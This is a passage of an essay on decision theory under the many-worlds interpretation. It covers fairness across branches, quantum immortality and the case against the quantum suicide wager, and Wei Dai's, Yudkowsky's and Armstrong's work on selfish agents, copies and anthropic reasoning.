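V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where w is a branch's weight and u is how good the agent finds what happens there. The agent may choose any u it likes, including the square root above. What each branch contributes is proportional to its weight and doesn't depend on any other branch.

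Some concerns about fairness don't fit this form, because they are about the difference between branches. For two branches, an agent that dislikes inequality could use

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ − k w₁w₂ |u₁ − u₂|

where k measures how much it dislikes inequality. With more branches, it subtracts such a term for every pair. This is a simple case of a general formula that Kent gives for agents who care about how fortunes are distributed. If k is 1/2, R is worth 3 − 1/2 × 2/9 × 9 = 2, so the agent prefers a safe payment of 2.5.

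Both agents prefer the safe payment, but the second can reverse its preference because of what happens in other branches. Suppose a measurement has two results of equal weight. One gives the village 9, and the other leads to a choice between R and the safe 2.5. If the second agent plans to take R, the village will have 9 in branches with a total weight of 2/3 and nothing in the rest, so the plan is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If it plans to take the safe payment, the plan is worth 5.75 − 0.81 = 4.94. The agent therefore plans to take R, but a successor that applies the formula only to its own future will prefer the safe payment.

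This can't happen with a linear value, because the branch with the guaranteed 9 adds the same amount to both plans. The agent with the non-linear value violates diachronic consistency unless its successors keep caring about branches they can no longer affect. Price's objection is strongest here, because no change to the utilities within branches can reproduce this agent's choices.

Such values can also count against benefits that harm nobody. If k is greater than 3/2, the agent would rather give the village nothing in either branch than take R. Price describes a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it unjust. Carroll likewise imagines people who care only about equality. They would approve of an experiment that might make everyone's life either much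 better or slightly better if only one of these happened, but they would object if both happened in different branches. Carroll thinks inequality between people in different worlds shouldn't matter much.

Greaves suggested in a 2007 panel discussion that distributive justice is the wrong comparison because all the successors are the agent, whereas the children are different people. Price answers that decision theory concerns what the agent wants now, whoever receives it. That is true, but Greaves's point can be adapted to the village. Each villager has successors in both branches, so R doesn't favour some villagers over others the way the will favours six children over the seventh.

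### Variety and sharing

Other agents may want their successors' lives to differ. The philosopher Adam Elga gave the example of a student who prefers physics to history but likes both, and would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. A linear value function with fixed utilities for physics and history can't rank this mixture above both pure options, because an average of two utilities can't exceed the larger one.

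Wallace asks what stops the successor who is studying history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't harm the successor in the other branch. If the history student would switch, the original plan violates diachronic consistency. If not, the student must value "history, after letting a measurement decide" more highly than plain history. The two are then different rewards, and the Born rule applies as usual. Someone in a single-outcome world can have the same preference, for instance because tossing a coin relieves them of the decision.

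Kent isn't persuaded that the first possibility is irrational. Someone can be glad that one of their successors will be a king and another a beggar, while knowing that the beggar will try to become a king. For the beggar, the misery of begging outweighs any satisfaction at the variety. Kent adds that people's values change anyway, so they are at best approximately consistent over time.

Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, side with Wallace against Price but still find a case where believers in many worlds should act differently. Ann and Bill have a painful illness that will last a week, and the only dose of a drug would relieve 6 units of Ann's pain or 4 of Bill's. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance would relieve 5.2 units on average. If only one outcome occurs, Papineau and Rowe would give the drug to Ann, because a chance of relief does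 Bill no good if he loses. But if many-worlds is true and a quantum measurement decides the lottery, Ann gets relief in one branch and Bill in the other. The lottery then shares the dose between them, as if they had taken turns over many weeks. If this fairness is worth more than the 0.8 units of relief lost on average, the lottery is better than giving the drug to Ann.

The argument seems to need a value that isn't linear in weight. If Ann's branch has weight w, the average relief is 6w + 4(1 − w), which is highest when Ann always gets the drug. One could follow Wallace and add a bonus to each branch because a fair lottery took place there, but the same bonus would be available in a single-outcome world, where Papineau and Rowe say that the lottery achieves nothing. So the bonus has to depend on the other person getting relief in another branch. A nurse in Bill's branch would then face the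 same temptation as the history student, because giving the dose to Ann after all would relieve two more units of pain and leave the other branch unchanged.

### Totals that grow with time

Unweighted totals raise a different problem because they grow whenever a branch splits. Carroll imagines a machine that keeps measuring an electron's spin, alternating between two axes. If life is good on the whole, and every measurement makes two equally good copies of the universe, the total doubles each time. By this measure, turning the machine on would be the best deed in history, even though it would make no difference to anyone's life.

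Moorhouse's *Ethics in Many Worlds* applies the same reasoning to ordinary plans. Suppose someone can book five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days, at the same price and with no lasting effects. In a single world, the five hours are better. But if every world splits into two each day, there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds after ten days, so the later visit provides 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 hours of enjoyment, compared with 5 today. By the same reasoning, an hour at the dentist today is better than half an hour in ten days, which would add up to 512 unpleasant hours.

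Moorhouse is concerned with what is morally best, and suggests imagining that the visit is for somebody else, so that questions of personal identity don't interfere. The conclusion doesn't require much confidence in the doubling model either. If c is one's credence in it and the alternative is a single world, the later visit has an expected total of

2,048c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 2,046c

This exceeds 5 if c is greater than 3/2,046, or about 0.15%. For a visit in thirty days, a credence of about one in 700 million would be enough. Moorhouse compares this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. People who care about average rather than total welfare can avoid the conclusion, since copying everyone leaves the average unchanged.

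Jeff Kaufman's *Many-worlds implies the future matters more* (2012) had made a similar argument about whether to take a chocolate break in one hour or in two. He concluded that people should save more and favour charities whose benefits lie far in the future, such as those trying to prevent human extinction, over those that distribute mosquito nets now. He retracted the argument the same day, crediting Mitchell Porter's comment with showing what he had missed.

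The usual reply is that branching doesn't change the total weight. After ten days, each of the 1,024 branches has a weight of 1/1,024. If enjoyment counts in proportion to weight, the later visit is worth 1,024 × 2 × 1/1,024 = 2, and today's is worth 5. On this view, Carroll's machine achieves nothing, because it only divides the same weight among more branches.

In a reply that doesn't mention weight, Vinding follows the physicist Max Tegmark in suggesting that the worlds were there all along and merely become different from one another. If there are already 1,024 worlds today, today's visit provides 5,120 hours and the later one 2,048, so the ratio is again 5 to 2. This reply works only if worlds that are still exactly alike count separately. Moorhouse doubts that they do, because several identical patterns lying on top of one another might amount to a single mind, like sheets of cellophane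 printed with the same picture.

### Is weight an amount of something?

Anyone who counts enjoyment by weight has to think of weight as a measure of how much enjoyment there is. Greaves comes close to this view when she says that low-weight successors are no less real, but that there is less of them. In an excerpt on Lit Hub, Carroll supports the view with an analogy to energy. Physicists must multiply the energy in each branch by the branch's weight, or energy wouldn't be conserved, and Carroll thinks it makes sense to treat utility the same way.

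Moorhouse points out that value doesn't generally follow physical quantities of this kind. A computer that simulates a brain doesn't have more valuable experiences if its parts are made of lead. A branch's low weight doesn't make the experiences in it fainter either, as Vaidman acknowledges and Khawaja stresses in defending branch counting. If all that matters about a pain is how it feels, it is hard to see why the weight of its branch should matter.

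A commenter on Moorhouse's post replies that weight is a generalized way of counting experiences, not a property of each one. This is a good answer to the point about faintness. A headache feels the same whether one person has it or a thousand people do, but a thousand headaches are worse. But the commenter gives no reason to treat weight as a number of experiences. Kent imagines universes where there would be such a reason. In one, technologically advanced beings run three identical simulations of one result and one of the other. In another, they run one simulation of each but make all feelings three times as intense after the first result. In both universes, the first result would plausibly deserve 3/4 of the importance. If the beings only wrote 3/4 and 1/4 in the sky, however, nobody would have a reason to care about the numbers. Weight in quantum mechanics doesn't correspond to a definite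 number of copies or to a difference in intensity.

The commenter also argues that people should use the same weights for moral value as for prediction. A selfish person plans according to what they can expect to experience, and it would be strange to count other people's experiences by a different measure. Kent's universe with the intensified feelings shows that the two sets of weights can differ, because the first result has 3/4 of the importance there but occurs only about half the time in most of the simulations.

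Moorhouse gives another example against the view that splitting dilutes value. Suppose every component of a conscious computer made of wires and relays is split lengthwise, making two thinner computers that perform the same computation. After ten rounds there are 1,024 computers, and each is presumably as conscious as the first. If thinner wires don't make an experience count for less, perhaps lower weight doesn't either. Some people would deny that the extra computers add anything. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the view that exact copies of an experience have no additional value, because there is no well-defined number of physical copies. Anyone who holds this view can't also say that a branch of higher weight matters more because it contains more copies.

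Unlike branches, the computers can be counted, which matters for Moorhouse's threshold. A person who is 99% sure that weight measures an amount still has a 1% credence that every branch counts in full, which is more than the 0.15% needed to choose the later visit. Thinking of weight as an amount is therefore not enough to defeat the argument. A better defence is that there is no total number of branches for the rival view to use, since nothing in quantum mechanics corresponds to the 1,024.

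## The goal of surviving when some successors die

A successor who loses an ordinary bet is still there to regret it, but wherever the goal "I go on living" fails, no successor is left. Some physicists and philosophers have concluded that anyone who believes in many worlds should always expect to survive, an idea they call quantum immortality. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, calls them immortalists. Their opponents, the mortalists, think the risk of death matters just as much as in a single world. Neither position makes it reasonable to risk one's life, even if the immortalists are right about what to expect.

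To compare the positions, suppose that with bet R, the up-successor, with weight 1/3, still lives and gets 9, but the down-successor, with weight 2/3, now dies. With bet S, both successors live and get 4. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the agent values its own death at 0 and that nobody else is affected.

### The argument for expecting to survive

David Lewis presented the argument in a 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, which appeared in print in 2004, after his death. It has three steps:

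1. An agent can experience only branches in which it is alive.
2. Before a measurement, the agent's expectations should cover only what it can experience afterwards.
3. At least one branch contains a living successor, so the agent should expect to survive.

The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction Part 2* explains that David Lewis thought it was nonsense to expect "life or death", because there is no experience of being dead. In a letter to the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, he said he had held this view since about 1960 and that one surviving branch was enough. This fits the plural wish "let us survive" that he attributed to people about to split.

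The first premise is true in any model of the world, so Wallace objects that the same reasoning would imply that people in a single world shouldn't expect death either. O'Brien replies that only branching guarantees a later person who continues the agent's experience. On Parfit's view of survival, the agent's life then goes on without a break, with one successor instead of two. This reply answers Wallace's objection, but it doesn't show that the agent should ignore the branch where they die when forming expectations.

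### Renormalizing over survivors

If the agent keeps the weights of both branches, R is worth 3, as before, and S is better. An immortalist instead drops the branch without a survivor and divides by the weight that remains, so that the weights again add up to one. This is called renormalization, and it makes R worth

(1/3 × 9) / (1/3) = 9

Dropping a branch is different from giving it a utility of 0. If the agent valued death at −30, R would be worth −17 with the original weights but still 9 after renormalization. R would still be worth 9 if the surviving branch had a weight of one in a million. An agent that renormalizes therefore ignores both how bad it finds death and how much weight the branches where it dies have.

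Peter J. Lewis defended renormalization in 2000, arguing that an observer's probabilities should cover only the outcomes in which the observer has successors. Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, calls this premature. The survivor can be certain of having survived, because the matter is settled on that branch. But before the measurement the agent is on an earlier branch, from which survival has a probability of only 1/3, so the survivor's later certainty gives the agent no reason to be certain beforehand.

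O'Brien objects that Papineau assumes objective probabilities, although every outcome occurs in the many-worlds model and the dispute is about how weights should guide expectations. This is a fair criticism of Papineau's wording, but immortalists also need the weights whenever more than one branch has a survivor. If Adlam and Barandes are right that the many-worlds interpretation cannot account for the Born rule, neither side has a basis for the weights it uses.

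Renormalization also makes an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose that an earlier measurement leads to the choice between R and S with weight 1/4. With weight 3/4, it leads to a branch where the agent lives and gets 0. The agent can plan in advance what to choose:

| Plan | Value with the original weights | Value after renormalization |
|---|---|---|
| Take R if the choice arises | 0.75 | 0.9 |
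| Take S if the choice arises | 1 | 1 |

The renormalizing agent plans to take S. But a successor that faces the choice will renormalize over its own future, value R at 9 and S at 4, and take R. This violates Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency. Both successors are alive when the choice arises, so the conflict doesn't depend on what preferences the dead might have.

The example weakens O'Brien's argument that the Deutsch–Wallace proof cannot settle the dispute. O'Brien reasons that the proof ranks acts by their rewards, and immortalists deny that death counts as one of the rewards in a purely self-interested calculation. An immortalist can take that position, but renormalizing still violates one of the proof's axioms, so the immortalist has to reject that axiom too.

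### Death as a lost future

Mortalists reject the second premise. Papineau contrasts two decision rules. Under the first, an agent considers only what happens to their living successors. Under the second, the agent weighs every outcome by its probability, whether or not they have a successor to experience it. A believer in many worlds who follows the second rule treats the risk of death as other people do.

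Someone might prefer the first rule because they think only experiences have value. Papineau replies that a person can reasonably want a secret garden to flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if experiences are what make a future valuable, a future without them is worse than one with them. The first rule would also be correct if branches existed only where a mind experienced them, since there would then be no branch in which the agent was dead. But on most versions of the theory, including those based on decoherence, branches can exist without minds.

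Carroll gives a more personal version of the reply. Many people dislike the prospect of their lives ending, apart from any grief it would cause, and the branch where they die is as real as the one where they survive. After the split, the successors are different people, so one successor's survival doesn't compensate for the other's death.

On the mortalist view, then, losing a future is bad in proportion to its weight. In a single world, R would give the agent a 2/3 chance of losing everything they still hoped to do. With branching, the agent is certain to lose this in branches with a total weight of 2/3. Wallace adds that an agent who prefers life to death must also prefer living in the high-weight branches and dying in the low-weight ones to the reverse. This follows from the dominance lemma, but Wallace doesn't claim to refute the immortalists decisively. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds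 Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, is less cautious and calls the inference from many worlds to certain survival a fallacy.

O'Brien thinks the two sides are answering different questions. "What should I expect to happen?" covers every branch, and its answer comes from the Born rule. "In which future should I expect to find myself?" is conditional on having a successor, so branches without one are irrelevant. O'Brien compares it to asking what sort of home one could give a child, which has nothing to do with where one would live without children. To show that the second question is the wrong basis for a decision, mortalists would have to assume either that each person has a hidden identity that ties them to one branch in advance, or that it is a basic fact that rational agents must care about branches where they are absent. O'Brien considers both assumptions unattractive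 for Carroll, Papineau and Wallace, who want to add as little as possible to the quantum state.

The conditional question makes sense, but it is a poor guide to a choice that affects whether the condition holds. An investor can ask what a company's shares will earn if it doesn't go bankrupt, but shouldn't choose between companies on the answer alone. The second assumption is also stronger than mortalists need, because they don't have to show that every rational agent must care about its lost futures. Most people already care about them, and learning that other branches exist gives them no obvious reason to stop.

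O'Brien's positive case for the immortalists is psychological. He imagines a society that discovers, after twenty years, that its main source of energy should be destroying it almost constantly. He expects people there to lose their fear and come to rely on surviving. He may be right, but people also get used to dangers they would be wrong to ignore, and in this case only the survivors can get used to the danger. O'Brien acknowledges this bias but still treats people's adjustment as evidence of what they really value.

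### Is survival evidence for many worlds?

Suppose someone considers the single-outcome and many-worlds models equally credible, then survives an event in which survival had a weight of 1/3. If the many-worlds model made survival certain, their credence in it should rise to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If survival counts as 1/3 on both models, as it does on Greaves and Myrvold's account, their credence should stay at 1/2.

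Papineau defends the second answer. According to O'Brien, Papineau argues that the survivor learns "I am the one who survived", which is more specific than "someone survived" and no more likely with many worlds than without. O'Brien compares this to a debate about why the constants of physics seem fine-tuned for life. A popular explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers can only find themselves in one that permits life. The philosopher Roger White objected that the other universes don't make it any likelier that this one would permit life. O'Brien argues that anyone who accepts Papineau's reasoning should also accept White's and give up this kind of explanation. Yet Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all expressed sympathy for explaining fine-tuning this way.

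O'Brien also argues that Papineau's reasoning requires a strong view of personal identity. After a spin measurement, "I am the observer who saw up" is informative because there is another observer who saw down. If only one successor is alive, "I am the survivor" seems trivially true. It is informative only if "I" referred to one particular person before the event, as it does on the view that two persons overlap. O'Brien concludes that many people who believe in many worlds might do better to accept survival as evidence.

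Oddly, though, the survival would be evidence only for the survivor. A bystander who sees the person survive has observed something with a probability of 1/3 on either model, so they have no reason to change their mind. The survivor and the bystander could know all the same facts about the event and still disagree about what it showed. Peter J. Lewis suggested that the many-worlds theory could not be publicly tested in that case, though Papineau finds the argument inconclusive. Wallace says that the question doesn't affect the case for many worlds anyway, because the wager is only a thought experiment.

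### Survival need not mean survival unharmed

David Lewis thought his conclusion was bad news. When something would normally be fatal, the branches where a person survives with serious injuries usually have much more weight than those where they escape unharmed. According to *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce 2004), Lewis ended his lecture by warning that people should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Papineau notes that Lewis saw this as a reason to wish the theory false, which is different from a reason to believe it false.

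The warning changes the value of R even for an agent that renormalizes. Suppose the agent survives unharmed with weight 1/3 and gets 9, survives badly injured with weight 1/6, and dies with weight 1/2. If the injury has a utility of −20, R is worth

(1/3 × 9 − 1/6 × 20) / (1/2) ≈ −0.67

This is far below S. An agent that accepts Lewis's premises therefore still has strong reasons to avoid danger.

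Others doubt that Lewis's bleak future would follow. Bruce reports that Deutsch expects most very long lives to be reasonably healthy, because they would result from advances in medicine. Bruce replies that this is little comfort to someone who has just had a terrible accident. The physicist Max Tegmark, a well-known defender of the survival argument, points out that consciousness can fade gradually. Wallace similarly argues that consciousness depends on a large group of neurons and can dwindle until almost nothing is left.

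These replies also weaken the case for expecting to survive. If consciousness has no sharp boundary, it is unclear which branches the agent should keep when it renormalizes. Death also usually takes time. If both successors exist for a while after the branching, each can reason, like the sleeper in one of two identical rooms, that it has a 2/3 probability of being on the fatal branch. O'Brien avoids this problem by considering only idealized cases with no delay between branching and death, so his argument doesn't cover ordinary causes of death.

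### Why the wager is still unreasonable

Suppose we grant the immortalists everything, including that the agent will survive unharmed. It would still be unreasonable to accept R, because other people lose the agent in branches with a total weight of 2/3. These branches contain living people, so the agent has no grounds for leaving them out. O'Brien accepts this and limits renormalization to the value an agent gets from its own experiences. If L is the harm to everyone else in the fatal branch, R is worth

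9 − 2/3 × L

R ranks below S if L is greater than 7.5. On this scale, the agent gains only 5 by surviving R instead of taking S, and the harm that a death does to family and friends far outweighs a modest prize.

The agent can also object for its own sake. Someone who is sure of having a successor tomorrow may still not want to lose two thirds of their future, and a caring measure can express this preference. If "I go on living" means only that some successor survives, almost any act achieves the goal. It is better translated as "as much of my future as possible continues", measured by weight. S then achieves the goal completely, and R only to degree 1/3.

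## Three ways to build an agent that cares about itself

An agent that wants as much of its future as possible to continue needs a way to tell which later people belong to that future. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai compares three designs for a selfish agent. A percept agent, such as AIXI, has a utility function that scores only the inputs it receives. A fixed-description agent has a utility function over the whole world that includes a detailed description of the agent. A changing agent also has a utility function over the whole world, but the agent starts out caring about everyone. Whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Other people soon see different things, so it ends up caring only about itself and any exact copies.

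In a single world without copies, all three agents look after the same person. Wei Dai doesn't apply the designs to branching, but the bet on the spin can show how they would differ there. R pays 9 if the spin is up and nothing if it is down, S pays 4 either way, and up has weight 1/3.

### The bet under each design

Before the measurement, a percept agent treats anyone whose inputs will continue its own history as itself. Two successors will qualify, one who sees 9 on the display and one who sees 0, so the agent needs weights to combine them. AIXI takes its weights from its beliefs about the next input. In a many-worlds model, the agent must derive or postulate the Born rule to form those beliefs. With those weights, R is worth 3 and S is worth 4.

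As in the case of the sleeper and the two rooms, the successors agree until they look that S was the better choice. The up-successor then wishes the agent had chosen R. Its utility function hasn't changed, but its beliefs about its location have.

A fixed-description agent might care about "the robot with serial number 7 that left the factory on Monday". Both successors fit this description at every stage. The designer can't exclude one by adding details about the robot's past, because the successors share that past. A detail about the future would work, such as "and that will see spin-up". But an agent with that description would always take R, and its down-successor would spend its life working for the benefit of the up-successor in the other branch.

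If the description fits both successors, the utility function has to specify how much each one counts. The designer could use the Born weights or weight both successors equally. Equal weights would make R worth 4.5. Whichever weights the designer chooses, they still apply after the successors look at the result. With Born weights, even the up-successor, which received 9, still thinks S was the better choice, because it also cares about the down-successor.

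A changing agent cares about both successors before the measurement. The rule for when it stops caring about someone doesn't specify how much the remaining people count, so its utility function also needs weights. After the measurement, the successors still care about each other until they look at the result, because until then they have observed the same things. Selfishness would make little difference before they look anyway. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that a copy that can't tell which one it is has no way to favour itself, so it may have to maximize the winnings of all the copies even if it doesn't care about the others.

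This narrowing would happen constantly. Wallace thinks that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are really beliefs about where we are in a branching reality. On that view, a changing agent that sees rain stops caring about its successors in the sunny branches.

Whether the successors still care about each other doesn't affect most decisions. A successor can affect only its own branch, and if its values are linear in weight, it can ignore the others. A fixed-description agent and a changing agent would therefore make the same choices after looking, although they would feel differently about the results.

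### An offer from a reliable predictor

To reveal the difference, something has to connect the branches. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a predictor, Omega, that is always right and always honest. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

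1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

After tails, however, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing.

Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, which leaves almost nobody to receive the reward. Replacing the coin with the spin measurement turns this into a problem about branching. Suppose that Omega asks the down-successor for 1, and gives the up-successor 9 if it predicts that the down-successor would pay. With Born weights, being willing to pay is worth 1/3 × 9 − 2/3 × 1, or about 2.33, and refusing is worth 0. All three agents want the down-successor to pay, both before the measurement and after it, until they look at the result.

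After seeing down, the percept agent refuses to pay. A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay explains why, using a simplified AIXI with one hypothesis for heads and one for tails. Once this AIXI learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails hypothesis a probability of 1, so paying can only reduce its expected utility. Another participant suggests telling AIXI to maximize the winnings of all its copies. The reply is that AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so it can't find itself or its copies in any of them.

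The changing agent also refuses to pay after seeing down, because it no longer cares about the up-successor. The fixed-description agent still cares about that successor. It counts the 9 in the other branch as 3 and its own loss as 2/3, so it has a reason to pay.

| Agent | Whom it cares about after seeing down | Where its weights come from | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percept agent | Whoever receives its next inputs | Its beliefs about those inputs | No |
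| Fixed-description agent | Both successors | Its utility function | Yes, if it treats its choice as settling the prediction |
| Changing agent | The down-successor | Its utility function, until it looks | No |

The condition in the table is necessary because the payment doesn't cause the reward. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) notes that an agent using orthodox causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of an act, wouldn't pay even if it cared about the other world. Wei Dai proposed UDT, or updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy specifies an action for every possible observation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the agent's attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

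Percept agents and changing agents can also secure the reward by adopting a general rule, before the measurement, of doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to. But as *Disentangling four motivations* points out, this gives an agent that comes into existence after the coin has landed no reason to pay. Such an agent does have a reason if it cares about another world that it believes is real. The many-worlds model matters here because the up-successor exists in it. In a single-outcome model, the down-successor would be paying for someone who never existed. Branching wouldn't help if Omega used the parity of a distant digit of π instead of the spin, since the digit is the same in every branch.

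Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency doesn't forbid the refusal, because the successors disagree: the up-successor wants the payment made and the down-successor no longer does. The agent's plan still fails, because the down-successor is the one that has to pay. An agent could reduce the problem by keeping some of its concern for the other branch. If the down-successor gives the up-successor's winnings a fraction k of their former weight, it pays when 3k > 2/3, or k > 2/9. But it will still refuse some larger payments that the earlier agent wanted it to make.

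Ordinary copies can disagree in the same way without a predictor. In another example from the discussion, someone is about to split into two copies, one of which will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other. Before the split, an egoist hopes the copy who chooses will give the 2 units to the other. After the split, that copy, if still an egoist, takes the 1 unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to become some other kind of agent before splitting.

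### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Wei Dai expects a changing agent to solve this problem by freezing its current values, which would make it a fixed-description agent. If it freezes them before the measurement, it will always care about both successors and will pay Omega. If it waits until it has seen down, it will care only about the down-successor from then on.

A person might react differently and try to rewind their values to an earlier stage, on the grounds that observations should never have changed them. A down-successor that rewound its values to just before the measurement would care about the up-successor again. But it has no obvious reason to stop there, and if it rewound to before its first observation, it would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. Wei Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them inconsistent.

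Wei Dai also doubts that people are fixed-description agents, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replies that a brain needs only a pointer to itself. It works like a computer's memory address, which leads to different data on different computers. Branching copies the pointer along with the brain, so each successor's pointer refers to that successor, whereas a description would still fit both. Once they have looked, successors with pointers care only about themselves, as a changing agent's successors do.

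### Yudkowsky's anthropic trilemma

A percept agent has to know which inputs to expect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) that copying makes this very difficult. ("Anthropic" refers to reasoning from one's own existence or location.) In his example, a person who is a computer program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The program pauses before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, runs them for ten seconds so that they all experience winning, and then merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, a single program wakes up.

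If a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one, then winning accounts for 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 units, compared with about 1 for losing, so the buyer should be about 99.9% confident of waking up to a win. After the merger, the winner should expect to remain a winner.

Despite its name, the trilemma has five horns:

1. Accept the conclusion. People could then use temporary computing power to steer their own experience into the branches they like, which Yudkowsky compares to having psychic powers.
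2. Expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this to Yudkowsky. It breaks the ordinary rules of probability, because someone who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won ten seconds later. The probability of having won after fifteen seconds should therefore also be about 99.9%.
3. Deny that anyone has a future of their own to anticipate. There are different experiences at different times, but no thread connects them.
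4. Deny that extra copies add any weight to an experience. In a universe large enough to contain at least one copy of everything, the experiences of brains that form by chance would then count as much as ordinary ones. The trick might also still work if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before the merger.
5. Note that quantum branching avoids the problem, because neither splitting the winning branch nor merging the parts again would change its total weight.

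The fifth observation explains why the trilemma doesn't arise for R and S but doesn't solve the problem for programs. The number of processors running a mind can go up or down, and Yudkowsky knows of no rule for them that would preserve a total the way quantum mechanics does.

The third horn, that no thread connects experiences, calls selfishness into question. If it is true, Yudkowsky in five seconds and the singer Britney Spears in five seconds are two people, and neither is really the continuation of Yudkowsky now. A selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because someone else would hit the ground. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe and isn't convinced that caring about one's own future experience is incoherent.

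The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a thread. As Baxter notes, theories of personal persistence like Parfit's don't need one. Yudkowsky in five seconds will have Yudkowsky's memories and intentions, and Spears won't, so an agent can coherently care about its future self and not about someone else. If an agent has several continuations, though, it must decide how much to care about each, and its old goal may not specify this.

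A commenter on the essay illustrates the difficulty. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour, and you could spend that hour making 99 copies of yourself that will escape the torture. If you go by what you should expect to experience, the copies reduce the probability of torture from 100% to 1%, but they don't change how much torture there will be. An updateless agent doesn't need to know what to expect, but it does need to know whether it wants to reduce that probability or the amount of torture. The commenter, who had been thinking about such questions since 1997, saw no obvious way to translate preferences about anticipated experience into the kind of utility function that an updateless agent uses. Asked again twelve years later, the commenter reported no significant progress.

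### Probability as care about worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai applies the idea of caring to probability in general. The essay considers four interpretations of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

| Interpretation | What the weights express |
|---|---|
| Only one world is real | Beliefs about which one it is |
| All worlds are real | Beliefs about which one the agent is in |
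| Worlds are real to different degrees | How real each one is |
| All worlds are real | How much the agent cares about each one |

Wei Dai leans towards the last of these. It resembles Greaves's caring measure over the branches of one quantum state, but Wei Dai's weights cover every possible world, including worlds with different laws of physics.

All four interpretations have trouble explaining where the weights come from. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains some information. For example, an agent could suppose that a simple universal computer generated its world from a random input. Its weights would then depend on which universal computer it assumed, and nothing it knows would justify that choice. Wei Dai finds this arbitrariness easier to accept in values than in beliefs, because people are allowed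 to value what they like. But Dai also concedes that this may only move a hard problem into the theory of value, where it may never be solved.

Commenters object that this would permit wishful thinking, because if the weights are a matter of taste, someone could care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Wei Dai replies that thinking something doesn't make it so. Given the weights, there are still right and wrong decisions, and most people don't care only about the pleasant worlds. If someone proved that all possible worlds were real, few people would put all their money into lottery tickets. Those who would refuse already care more about worlds with simple, regular laws.

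One commenter answers that people avoid wishful thinking because it has always failed them. This assumes that the same person's experience will continue in the same regular world, so it relies on the thread of experience that the third horn of the trilemma denies.

Wei Dai's reply describes how people care but doesn't show that they ought to care that way. An agent that cared mostly about up-branches would take R, and on this interpretation it could only be wrong about what it cares about. The Deutsch–Wallace argument is more demanding, because under it such an agent violates the axioms. The argument can rule out such an agent because the quantum state already gives each branch a weight. Nothing similar gives weights to worlds with different laws, so the weights are much more arbitrary there than for the spin measurement.

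### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

If an agent's weights depend on what it cares about, some disputes about probability may be disputes about how copies value each other. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) makes this argument using the Sleeping Beauty problem. In one version, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can then buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

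"Halfers" think that a newly created person should give tails a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three people who might be asking the question exist after tails. Armstrong asks how much a person should pay for the coupon, instead of trying to settle which group is right. Identical people make identical decisions, so after tails either both buy it or neither does.

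Suppose the price is x and the person cares about the total welfare of all the copies. Buying is then worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so the person should buy at any price below £2/3. Someone who cares about the copies' average welfare counts the two gains after tails as one:

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

This person should pay at most £1/2. The two agree about the coin and everything else in the experiment, but one bets like a thirder and the other like a halfer.

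Selfish people can also disagree about how much to pay, depending on what they identify with. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes each is equally likely to be the one who exists after heads. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with her body, she doesn't care what happens if only Snow White exists. She loses x in a quarter of cases and gains 1 − x in half of them, so she will pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with her psychology, she cares about whoever exists after heads, because that person has exactly her mind. She then loses x in half of cases and gains 1 − x in the other half, so she will pay only up to £1/2.

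The results for selfish people require a further assumption. After tails, Sleeping Beauty gains nothing from Snow White's coupon, so she needs some other reason to treat their decisions as joint. Armstrong adds the principle that agents should act alike whenever the possible joint decisions and each agent's payoffs are the same. A causal decision theorist could reject this principle, because neither woman's choice affects the other's. For agents that aren't identical, anthropic decision theory relies on what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if all the agents hold them. Armstrong claims that agents can gain by adopting such beliefs, but not that rationality requires them to.

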